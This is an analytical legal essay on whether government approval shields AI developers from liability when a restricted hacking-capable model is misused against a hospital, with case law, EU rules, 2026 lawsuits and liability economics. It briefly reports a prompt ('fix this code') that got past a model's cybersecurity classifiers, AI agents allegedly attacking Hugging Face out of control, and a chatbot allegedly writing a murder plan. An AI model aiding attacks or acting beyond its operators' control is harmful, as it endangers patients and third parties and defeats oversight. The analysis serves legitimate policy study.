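A developer can meet all its duties during a suspension and still be sued later. Suppose the thief with the power company engineer's login strikes on June 28, 2026, two days after Lutnick let the approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. With the model's help, the thief breaks into a hospital's network, encrypts the patient records and demands a ransom. The hospital turns ambulances away for a week, cancels operations and spends $10 million rebuilding its systems. One patient dies after a longer ambulance journey. Nobody can find the thief, so the hospital sues Anthropic.

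As far as public reports show, no court has ruled on who is liable when someone misuses a model that a government has permitted. A judge would have to apply older rules about licensed products, criminals and government contractors.

### Duty and breach

In the United States, the hospital would rely mainly on state negligence law. It would have to prove that Anthropic owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

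American courts generally expect people whose own conduct creates a risk of physical harm to take reasonable care. They are much less willing to make a company protect strangers from other people's crimes. Anthropic would argue that it had no relationship with the hospital. The hospital would answer that Anthropic built the tool, left off the cybersecurity classifiers and opened the account, so the claim is about Anthropic's own conduct. The hospital probably has the better argument, because under the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of injury law, conduct can be negligent if it foreseeably gives a third party the chance to do wrong.

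The kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle, because many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss and most of the hospital's loss is financial. The hospital could argue that encrypted records are damaged property. The dead patient's family would not have this problem, but they would have to prove that a shorter journey would have saved the patient.

On breach, a court would ask what a reasonable developer would have done. The answer does not depend only on what other developers do. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, recall a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found the owner careless, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, later put the idea into a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless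 if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it lowers the chance of harm and L is the size of the loss. With invented numbers, suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a thief attacks someone through an approved account, that the average loss is $50 million, and that monitoring would stop 80% of such attacks. Monitoring then lowers the chance by 0.8 percentage points and saves $400,000 a year on average. If it costs $200,000 a year, a developer that does without it is careless.

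Anthropic would show the jury Lutnick's letter to support a regulatory compliance defence, which argues that a company that met the government's rules should not be liable for the harm. Under the Second Restatement of Torts, a company that obeys a regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions, such as driving below the speed limit in thick fog. The Third Restatement treats compliance as evidence of care.

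The letter would help Anthropic defend against a claim that the power company was an unsuitable customer, but it would hardly help against a claim that nobody watched the engineer's account.

A developer's promises could matter as much as the government's decision. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force, because courts can use them to decide what was reasonable. If the attack had happened in October, the hospital could also have cited the White House accord, in which Anthropic promised to monitor its models for cybersecurity threats after release.

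### Whether the thief's crime breaks the chain

The hospital must also show that the attack would probably have failed if Anthropic had taken the missing precaution. This is harder than showing that the thief used Mythos 5. If the missing precaution was monitoring, the hospital has to prove that someone would have noticed the attack in time. A monitoring team would have many chances to stop an attack that lasts three weeks, but it might not stop one that lasts two hours on a Saturday night.

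The weakness of the hospital's own systems also matters. Anthropic could argue that the model gave the thief little uplift, because the hospital had not fixed a well-known flaw and the thief could have used free software instead. That argument would be less convincing if the attack was difficult, because Anthropic's own tests showed that Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at turning flaws into working attacks.

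A careless person is often not liable for harm that someone else then causes by a deliberate crime, but the Restatement makes an exception where the likelihood of such a crime is one of the reasons the conduct was careless. For example, when a driver leaves the keys in a car and a thief runs somebody over, some courts have let the victim sue the driver and others have not, often depending on whether theft was likely in that place.

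The exception fits Mythos 5 unusually well, since Anthropic itself restricted the model over the risk of hacking. Anthropic acted responsibly in warning the public, but its warnings would be evidence for the hospital. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate, and argue that AI companies should likewise be liable for misuse.

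The jury could also blame the power company for losing the login and the hospital for its old software. In some states the hospital could still collect its whole award from Anthropic, which would then have to seek a contribution from the power company. In others Anthropic would pay only its own share of the award.

### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

Some approvals do protect a company from liability, through federal pre-emption of state law. The clearest case is *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which a balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during surgery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the device premarket approval after a detailed review of its safety and effectiveness. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that this approval barred most of the family's claims under state law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic,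 Inc* explains.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* rested on a clause in a 1976 statute that stops states from imposing requirements on medical devices "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The majority recalled that states had largely supervised new devices until the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive introduced in 1970, was linked to serious infections and several deaths, and thousands of people sued. Congress responded with the 1976 statute.

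After premarket approval, a manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to make changes that affect the device's safety, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*. This makes the protection easier to defend, since a jury could otherwise punish the company for keeping a design it was not free to change.

The result was different in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), although the manufacturer, the statute and the clause were the same. Lora Lohr's failed pacemaker had reached the market by a shorter route, in which the FDA checked only that a device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This review took officials about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval. The court let the Lohrs' claims proceed because the FDA had never really imposed its own safety design on the pacemaker.

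In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against a drug manufacturer even though the FDA had approved the drug and the warnings on its label. Diana Levine had lost part of an arm to gangrene after a clinician injected the anti-nausea drug in a risky way. Federal law had no clause expressly pre-empting state lawsuits over prescription drugs, and the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA. The court allowed for a defence if there was clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

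Lutnick's permission protects a developer from liability even less than the pacemaker's clearance protected its manufacturer. The export-control statute appears to have no clause that displaces ordinary injury suits. Officials decided who could receive Mythos 5 but, as far as anyone knows, did not dictate its design. Anthropic was free to add monitoring, require a second proof of identity or refuse to serve the power company, so it could have taken the precautions a careful jury would require while complying with Lutnick's terms.

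| Government decision | What officials decided | Could the company add protection by itself? | Does the decision block injury suits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval of a device (*Riegel*) | This design is safe and effective enough to sell | Not if the change affected safety, unless the FDA agreed | Mostly yes |
| Clearance of a similar device (*Lohr*) | The device is equivalent to one already on sale | Largely yes | Mostly no |
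| Approval of a drug and its label (*Wyeth*) | The drug is safe and effective with these warnings | Yes, it could strengthen a warning | No, unless the FDA would clearly have refused the change |
| Approval of military specifications (*Boyle*) | The equipment should have this design | No, the contract fixed the design | Yes, for the approved features, if the supplier passed on what it knew |
| Permission to supply Mythos 5 | These organisations may have access | Yes | Probably not |

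### A model built to government specifications

In a variation of the example, Anthropic builds a special version of Mythos 5 for a military cyber unit. The contract requires a model with no classifiers and no stored records, because the unit does not want a private company to hold evidence of its operations. Someone steals a login from the unit and uses the model to attack the hospital.

The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed, since it opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded $725,000. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that state law cannot make a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment if three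 conditions are met:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The first two conditions ensure that an official considered the feature. Without the third, a contractor would lose nothing by hiding a risk and might do so to save its contract. The majority also reasoned that contractors would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government through higher prices.

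Anthropic might meet all three conditions for the missing classifiers and records if it had told the unit what a thief could do with an unmonitored account. It would have less protection from liability if the hospital complained about the login system and the contract did not mention logins. In the majority opinion, Justice Scalia gave the example of an air conditioner that the government orders by cooling capacity alone. State law can still require a safety feature in it, because the manufacturer can add the feature and still meet the contract.

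Scalia's other example is close to what happened in June. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has shown no real interest in which way their hatches open. Anthropic had designed Mythos 5 and decided to lift its classifiers before the government drew up any list, and the government did not buy the model for the power company. On those facts the contractor defence would almost certainly fail.

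Justice Brennan, dissenting, feared that the approval might be "perhaps no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who had not noticed the defect. Lower courts have since disagreed about whether the defence applies beyond military equipment, which would matter to a developer working for a civilian agency.

An order to supply the power company would differ from permission to do so. In an older case that Scalia's opinion cites, a landowner sued a firm whose dike-building for the government had washed away 95 acres. The firm was not liable because Congress had validly authorised the work. A developer that supplied a model without safeguards under a binding order could try the same argument.

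### Skipped monitoring and an unrepaired flaw

Suppose instead that Anthropic turned off monitoring for the approved organisations because it assumed the government had vetted them. The permission would then hurt its defence. The hospital's lawyers would look for an internal message giving the government's approved list as the reason, and a jury would see that Anthropic had relied on a check that officials never said they had made. Anthropic's best remaining argument would be that the attack was too fast for monitoring to stop, so turning it off did not cause the harm.

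If a developer knowingly re-released a model with an unrepaired flaw, its liability would depend on how much the flaw helped the attacker beyond what other tools offered. Suppose Anthropic had returned Fable 5 on July 1 without the new classifier, and the thief had used the prompt "fix this code" to look for a way into the hospital. Anthropic would have known about the technique for weeks. But it had also found that weaker public models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so it might persuade a jury that the thief would have succeeded without Fable 5.

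A flaw that unlocked much more of the model's hacking ability could expose the developer to far greater liability. Many states allow punitive damages, extra money meant to punish, when a company knowingly disregards a serious risk. If officials had known about the flaw and accepted it, that would help the developer, though only as evidence. A developer that had kept the flaw from officials would not have that evidence.

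### Whether a suspension proves a defect

The hospital would want the jury to hear that the government had taken the same models offline two weeks earlier. In federal court, a judge can admit findings of fact from an official investigation unless they look untrustworthy. The published parts of Lutnick's June 12 letter contain few such findings. They cite the risk of foreign military use, which has little to do with whether a power company's login was safe. The dispute that led to the order was about Fable 5's classifiers, and Mythos 5 had no cybersecurity classifiers to get past.

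The suspension would be better evidence of what Anthropic knew, because after June 12 the company could not claim to be unaware that officials were worried about hacking. But this adds little, since Anthropic had been warning people about hacking since April.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops a victim from using a repair made after the injury to prove negligence or a defect, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix things. If a thief had attacked the hospital through Fable 5 on June 11, the hospital could not have used the new classifier to show that the old ones were defective. If the attack came in August, the rule would not apply because the repair came before the injury, and the hospital could argue that Anthropic knew how to build a better classifier and should have built it sooner.

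### Suing the government

Officials chose the power company, so the hospital might want to sue them too. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' carelessness. The most important exception here bars any claim based on a "discretionary function", even if an official abused that discretion.

The exception has protected officials who approve products. In 1984 the Supreme Court rejected claims over the government's certification of a Boeing 707 that later caught fire in flight. The court treated officials' decision to only spot-check the manufacturer's work as a policy choice that judges should not second-guess. Choosing which organisations may use Mythos 5, and how closely to examine them, looks like the same kind of choice.

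A victim has a better chance if an official skipped a step that the rules required. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that officials had licensed it without first receiving the test data that regulations required. The Supreme Court let that claim proceed because officials had no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule. The hospital would need a comparable rule for the June list, such as a requirement to check how each organisation protects its logins, but none has come to light.

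The government would be more exposed to liability if the stolen login belonged to an agency on the list. An employee who leaves a password on a desk is not making a policy decision, so a court might well treat the case as ordinary negligence.

### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that go on the EU market or into service after December 8, 2026. Each member country writes it into national law. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, so the older 1985 directive still governs them. However, a substantial modification through a software update counts as a new release.

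Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product, but the directive's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, make clear that it is, even when people use it over the internet. The recitals also count an AI system's provider as its manufacturer. Information as such is not a product, so a developer might argue that attack code is merely information. That argument would be weaker if the model had carried out the attack itself.

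Suppose the power company and the hospital are in France, and Anthropic supplies a later Mythos model there in 2027 to organisations on a government list. If Anthropic instead supplied that model only to American organisations, it might not have placed the model on the EU market, in which case a French victim would have no claim against Anthropic under the directive.

The hospital could not claim under the directive, which gives a right to compensation only to natural persons (human beings). The directive also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used professionally, so it does not cover the encrypted records or the $10 million rebuilding cost. The hospital would have to sue under ordinary French law, which the directive leaves in place. The dead patient's family could claim under the directive, and so could an insurer that had taken over a patient's rights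 by paying for treatment.

The family would then have to show that the model was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This may be their hardest task. A court must consider reasonably foreseeable use, but the recitals give examples of foreseeable misuse such as misuse by inattentive machine operators and children, and elsewhere refer to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A thief's break-in is predictable but not lawful. Anthropic could add that professional defenders need a model without cybersecurity classifiers. The family would have a better argument if they focused on the security of the service, for instance if it accepted a login from another country with only a password, because a cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective.

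If they succeed on that point, the thief's crime will not reduce Anthropic's liability, even though a third party also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The same rule probably covers the power company's carelessness and the hospital's old software, since the patient is responsible for neither.

Courts must take into account a recall or "any other relevant intervention relating to product safety" by a competent authority, but an intervention does not by itself create a presumption that the product is defective. If a French regulator had restricted the model because its login system was insecure, the family could cite that. An American export order fits that description much less well, because it came from a foreign department and its stated subject was military intelligence.

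Manufacturers escape liability if they prove that the defect is due to compliance with legal requirements. According to the recitals, compliance must be "precisely the reason" for the defect. A law that forbade Anthropic to keep records might meet this test if the lack of records were the defect. A permission to supply a model without classifiers would not, because Anthropic could have used classifiers and still complied. It is also unclear whether an American requirement would count.

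Two more rules weaken the case for waiting to see whether officials object. While a manufacturer can still update its software, it cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, or that the defect was a missing security update. For a hosted model, that period probably lasts as long as the model is on sale. If a manufacturer withholds relevant evidence after a court has ordered disclosure, the court presumes that the product was defective. A developer that chose not to keep records might have trouble under this rule, but the directive does not itself require companies to keep them.

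Neither a contract nor a national law may cap what the developer owes these victims. The right to compensation normally expires after ten years.

### The lawsuits and investigations of 2026

The American cases most similar to the hospital's arose from the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Victims' families and survivors say that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

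In a suit over a shooting, a widow replied that the First Amendment cannot shield OpenAI (Capriel 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). On November 25, OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss the amended suits (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

A ruling for OpenAI would help Anthropic less than it might seem. ChatGPT is open to almost anyone, and a user might have been planning many things other than a shooting. But Mythos 5 went only to a short list of organisations because of one particular danger, the same one that caused the harm in the hospital example. A ruling that a chatbot is not a product would help Anthropic more, because the hospital would then have to rely on negligence.

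Other suits test how far safeguards must reach. In one from November, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions and then wrote a personalised plan for murdering her husband. Earlier in the year, the chatbot company Character.AI settled claims against it, and courts declined to apply Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, to chatbots, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic probably could not use Section 230 as a defence against the hospital either.

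Several cases involve models that acted without a criminal user. On September 29, a nonprofit sued OpenAI in California over a July attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, an AI development platform. The nonprofit argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

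In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want to block further frontier development, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police and relies on a California statute. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under that statute, so a suit of this kind would not pay for the hospital's losses.

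State governments have concentrated on what companies told the public. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, alleging that it had concealed safety risks. Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI faces mounting lawsuits, state scrutiny over ChatGPT Health* calls this the first state-led suit against the company. In September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and cited Altman's calls for a slowdown in support (Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). The hospital's lawyers could use Anthropic's warnings about Mythos in much the same way.

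On October 14, eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe even though the chatbot's design endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

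A developer's marketing documents may matter most in deciding its liability. The law firm Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* describes how the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them. A developer that told customers it monitored Mythos 5 accounts, then stopped because the government had approved the users, would risk such a case even if nobody ever stole a login.

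## Whether approval should protect developers from lawsuits

Under present law, Lutnick's permission would probably not stop the hospital from suing Anthropic. Legislators could change that with a law that protects approved developers from lawsuits, and several have proposed one. Such a law would affect safety as well as the hospital's $10 million. A developer that expects to pay for the damage from attacks has a reason to prevent them, and legal protection removes that reason unless something else replaces it.

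### What a lawsuit adds to a rule

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer can spend $10 million on better monitoring, which cuts the chance of a $2 billion attack from 2% to 1%. The monitoring prevents $20 million of harm on average, so society gains if the developer buys it. A developer liable for the full harm saves that $20 million and buys the monitoring. A developer with immunity saves nothing and does not buy it unless a rule requires it. A developer that could pay only $500 million before going bankrupt saves 1% of that, or $5 million, so it does not buy the monitoring either.

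Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the general case in a model that he published in 1984. In the working paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumed that a company spends x on care and has an accident with probability p(x). The company chooses x to make this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here h is the harm, y is the most the company can pay and q is the chance that victims sue. Society would want the company to minimise x + p(x) × h instead. When victims might not sue or the harm exceeds what the company can pay, the company's expected payment is less than the expected harm, so it takes too little care.

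In the invented example, the monitoring is worth buying only if q × min(h, y) is more than $1 billion. Even a developer that could pay the full $2 billion would skip it if victims sued less than half the time. That could easily happen with hacking, because a hospital may never learn whether the thief used an AI model, or which one.

Unlike the threat of lawsuits, a rule also binds companies that have little money and companies that nobody sues. But regulators know less about each company's risks than the company does, so they tend to set one standard for everyone. In Shavell's numerical example, an accident could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, depending on the company, and the regulator cannot tell the companies apart. The best single rule makes each company spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for companies that would cause less than $55,000 of harm and too little for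 those that would cause more.

Shavell then combined the rule with lawsuits. If companies can pay up to $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, the best rule requires them to spend only $70. Companies that would cause more than about $13,000 of harm spend more than that because they might be sued. If companies can pay only $60,000 and victims sue half the time, lawsuits are too weak to improve on the rule alone, and the best rule again requires $86.12.

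The model also covers a regulator that knows about a danger the companies underestimate but cannot easily explain it to them, as can happen with classified intelligence. The best rule is then stricter, at $81 instead of $70 in one version of the example, but companies remain liable. In Shavell's basic model, immunity for companies that follow the rule never makes society better off, and at best makes no difference, when the lawsuits were too weak to matter.

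In the invented example, suppose a rule already requires the $10 million monitoring, and the developer's engineers find that spending another $4 million would cut the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.5%. The regulator doesn't know about this improvement. A developer liable for all the harm would buy it, because it would save $10 million in expected damages, while one with immunity has no financial reason to.

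The main weakness of the model is that it assumes courts never make mistakes. Real juries sometimes punish careful companies, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that the resulting uncertainty discourages companies from developing useful products. They suggest that officials could find out in advance how risky a company is and set safety standards accordingly. Meeting the standard should then block lawsuits entirely in some cases and only reduce the penalty in others.

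Probably the best economic argument for protecting AI developers is that fear of lawsuits could make them too cautious, since no court has settled what a careful developer would do. But this argument depends on officials having studied the risk and set a standard that fits it, and Lutnick is not known to have done so for Anthropic's safeguards. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to release models quickly, so the fear of lawsuits may instead keep them from releasing models too early.

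### Michigan's protection for drug companies

Michigan gave drug companies much the same protection that some AI developers want. Under a 1995 law, a patient generally could not win an injury suit over a drug if the FDA had approved it and the company sold it in line with that approval. The law did not protect companies that bribed officials or hid required information from the FDA.

Michigan's exception for hidden information was hard to use. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that a jury could not decide whether a company had deceived the FDA, so a patient needed a finding from the agency. Another appeals court disagreed, and in 2008 the Supreme Court split four to four on the question. Several AI proposals, including Ball's certification scheme, would remove protection from dishonest developers. Michigan's experience suggests that such a law should specify who decides whether a developer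 was dishonest, and should not leave that decision only to the agency that was deceived.

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle patients' claims. Michigan patients were largely excluded because state law protected makers of approved drugs from most lawsuits. Lawmakers repealed that protection at the end of 2023, effective February 2024.

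Michigan's law shows what victims can lose, but it is poor evidence about whether lawsuits make drugs safer. Michigan has about 3% of the US population, and a drug company makes the same pill for every state, so Merck had nearly the same reason to be careful whether or not Michigan's patients could sue. A study comparing drug injuries in Michigan and Ohio might find no difference even if lawsuits made drugs much safer. The law's supporters also hoped to keep drug companies in the state. Pfizer announced in 2007 that it would close its large research centre in Ann Arbor, but one closure does not prove that the law had no effect on jobs.

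Developers sell AI models nationwide. If only Illinois had protected them from lawsuits, Anthropic would have had almost as much reason to monitor its users as before, but some victims in Illinois would have lost their claims. Federal protection would be far more likely to change how developers behave.

### Insurance for nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what a US nuclear operator can owe for an accident, but it also requires money to be available for victims. Each site must have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large US reactors must contribute, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor. The insurance and contributions together come to about $16 billion. For a serious accident, operators also give up some of their usual legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

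This deals with part of Shavell's problem, because compensation does not depend on whether one company can pay. In the invented example, a law could require the developer with $500 million to insure itself for the other $1.5 billion. An insurer that could check the monitoring should charge about $15 million less for a developer that has it. Together with the developer's own $5 million saving, that makes the precaution worth buying. This would work only if insurers could tell good monitoring from bad, and they have little record of AI disasters on which to base prices. Nuclear operators contribute the same amount per reactor to the shared layer, regardless of how safe the reactor is.

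The American limit on nuclear liability is also low for the worst accidents. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost 21.5 trillion yen, or about $190 billion at the time. In the United States, Congress would have to decide whether to help with losses above $16 billion. Congress set up the scheme for ten years and in 2024 extended it to 2065, so legislators who give AI developers a temporary limit should probably expect it to last.

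A limit on liability may do less harm to safety in nuclear power than in AI because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at the plants and can shut them down. AI has no comparable regulator. Limiting AI developers' liability without also requiring insurance and inspections would leave out the parts of the nuclear system that protect the public.

### Bills that protect developers, and bills that do the opposite

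The Illinois shield would have given developers the most protection from lawsuits in return for the least demanding requirements. Connecticut's pilot protects them less, and the FRONTIER Act would not protect them at all.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, takes the opposite approach. In July it published a model bill that treats frontier development as unusually hazardous and would make developers liable for catastrophic harm, even if they argued that the model acted on its own. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and counts either disruption of critical infrastructure or $1 billion in property damage as a catastrophe. The harm to the hospital in the example might therefore qualify, although its losses were far below $1 billion.

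The Future of Life Institute (2026) also drafted a narrower model bill for states. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless somebody else had substantially altered the model. Courts would consider the developer's control mechanisms, safety protocols and pre-release testing when deciding whether a model was defective. The bill would also authorise joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole award from any responsible company.

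Making developers pay for harm without proof of carelessness would make it easier for victims to win, which raises q in Shavell's formula. It would not raise y, the amount a developer can pay. A developer that could pay only $500 million would still skip the $10 million monitoring, so this approach also needs compulsory insurance or a rule requiring monitoring.

### Lawsuits and federal pre-emption

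A bill can protect developers from lawsuits without mentioning them. The statute in *Riegel*, the burst-catheter case, barred only extra state "requirements", but the Supreme Court held that these included the duties courts enforce in injury suits. If Congress barred states from imposing requirements on frontier AI, a court might hold that the law also barred the hospital's suit.

According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill in September. It would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. It would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". If the secretary could enforce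 this duty of care but victims could not, a bill meant to make developers more careful might leave the hospital worse off.

In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, ARI (2026) and groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged Congress to set a strong minimum and let states go further. They objected to giving up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards".

Anthropic's position on pre-emption has shifted somewhat. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed something at least as strong as the company's own proposal. In October, the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, according to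 TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, told critics that the draft's pre-emption was meant to be narrow and that it preserved "the role of state common law on liability". The blogger thezvi quoted his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but still found the draft unacceptable, because its federal standard was too weak to justify overriding states at all. Cimino also described pre-emption as a common feature of federal law, citing the rules for high-risk medical devices, which ended the Riegel family's suit. If Anthropic wants injury claims to survive, the bill should say so in a separate clause, since courts may not read a general reference to narrow pre-emption as protecting them.

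### Amodei's November outline

On November 30 Amodei published an outline of possible legislation with five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally. Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test the models, and evaluators inside the companies would check safety practices, much as bank examiners do. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a stronger one. Models that reached certain levels of ability could not go further without matching safeguards.

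The government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the combined effect as close to a licence to train, and notes that Amodei asked for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. The government would have much more power than Lutnick used in June, but officials would face more legal limits on how they used it.

Amodei does not want this approval to protect developers, writing that "[s]imply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quoted this statement and agreed with it. Amodei also rejected relying on liability alone, and wanted any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. This position is close to Shavell's conclusion. It also fits Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois shield in April, even though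 Anthropic would have benefited from a shield.

The outline may leave victims without full compensation. Amodei wants developers to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault". If that means each company pays only its own share, the hospital would have to absorb the government's share of the losses, and the power company's too if that company went bankrupt. The Future of Life Institute's bills would put those risks on the developer instead.

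Strong approval powers are also in some tension with full liability. The more thoroughly an agency examines a model, the more its approval resembles the FDA review in *Riegel*, and the stronger a developer's claim that a jury should not overrule the agency's decision. As with drugs and medical devices, much would depend on whether the developer could still add its own safeguards.

Others doubt that the testing can work yet. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, told Business Standard that nobody could enforce a threshold until the measures of capability existed, and that Amodei had conceded they were still in development (*Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*). If he is right, approval would be weak evidence of safety for some time, which is another reason not to let it block lawsuits now.

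### Companies that sell AI to the military

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November proposal, warns that legal protections written for military equipment, such as the contractor defence, "can shield AI companies when their models fail", even for risks the companies should have anticipated. According to the proposal, the Pentagon had spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI quickly into military and intelligence work without the safety reviews and independent tests that a new weapon must pass.

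The government contractor defence in *Boyle* has a gap, because a supplier does not lose it by failing to look for dangers. A developer that never tested whether a thief could misuse an unmonitored military account would have nothing to disclose about that risk.

The proposal would make defence contractors report known risks, the limits of their testing and serious incidents. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented their systems could face civil liability. The government would also publish a scale of hazard levels, modelled on those for nuclear sites and biological laboratories, with required safeguards for each level. It would place federal examiners inside the leading companies.

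These changes are sensible, but the liability change covers fewer cases than the warning does. A company that carelessly failed to discover a risk has neither hidden it nor, in most cases, recklessly ignored it. The threat of a lawsuit would still be weak in those cases, so the required tests would have to find such risks.

Contractors sometimes lose in court. *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI*, a post on an AI safety forum, cites a 2026 appeals court decision that upheld a $42 million verdict against the defence contractor CACI. That case concerned the treatment of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, not equipment built to an approved design, so it would not help much in a lawsuit against a developer that had followed a detailed military contract.

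### Whether protection brings developers into oversight

Supporters of protection can reply that the promise of immunity might persuade developers to let inspectors in, which lawsuits do not do. In the invented example, this is true of some companies. Suppose a law gives immunity to any developer whose auditor confirms that it has bought the $10 million monitoring, and one developer could pay at most $800 million in damages. Without the law, that developer would expect to pay $16 million in damages on average. Monitoring would save it only $8 million, so it would not buy it. With the law, it could spend $10 million on monitoring and owe nothing, so it would buy the monitoring and the public would be safer.

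The same is true of any developer that could pay between $500 million and $1 billion. A poorer developer would not join, because its expected damages are less than $10 million. A richer one would have bought the monitoring anyway, but it joins to get rid of its remaining liability and then has no reason to buy the $4 million improvement that its engineers discovered.

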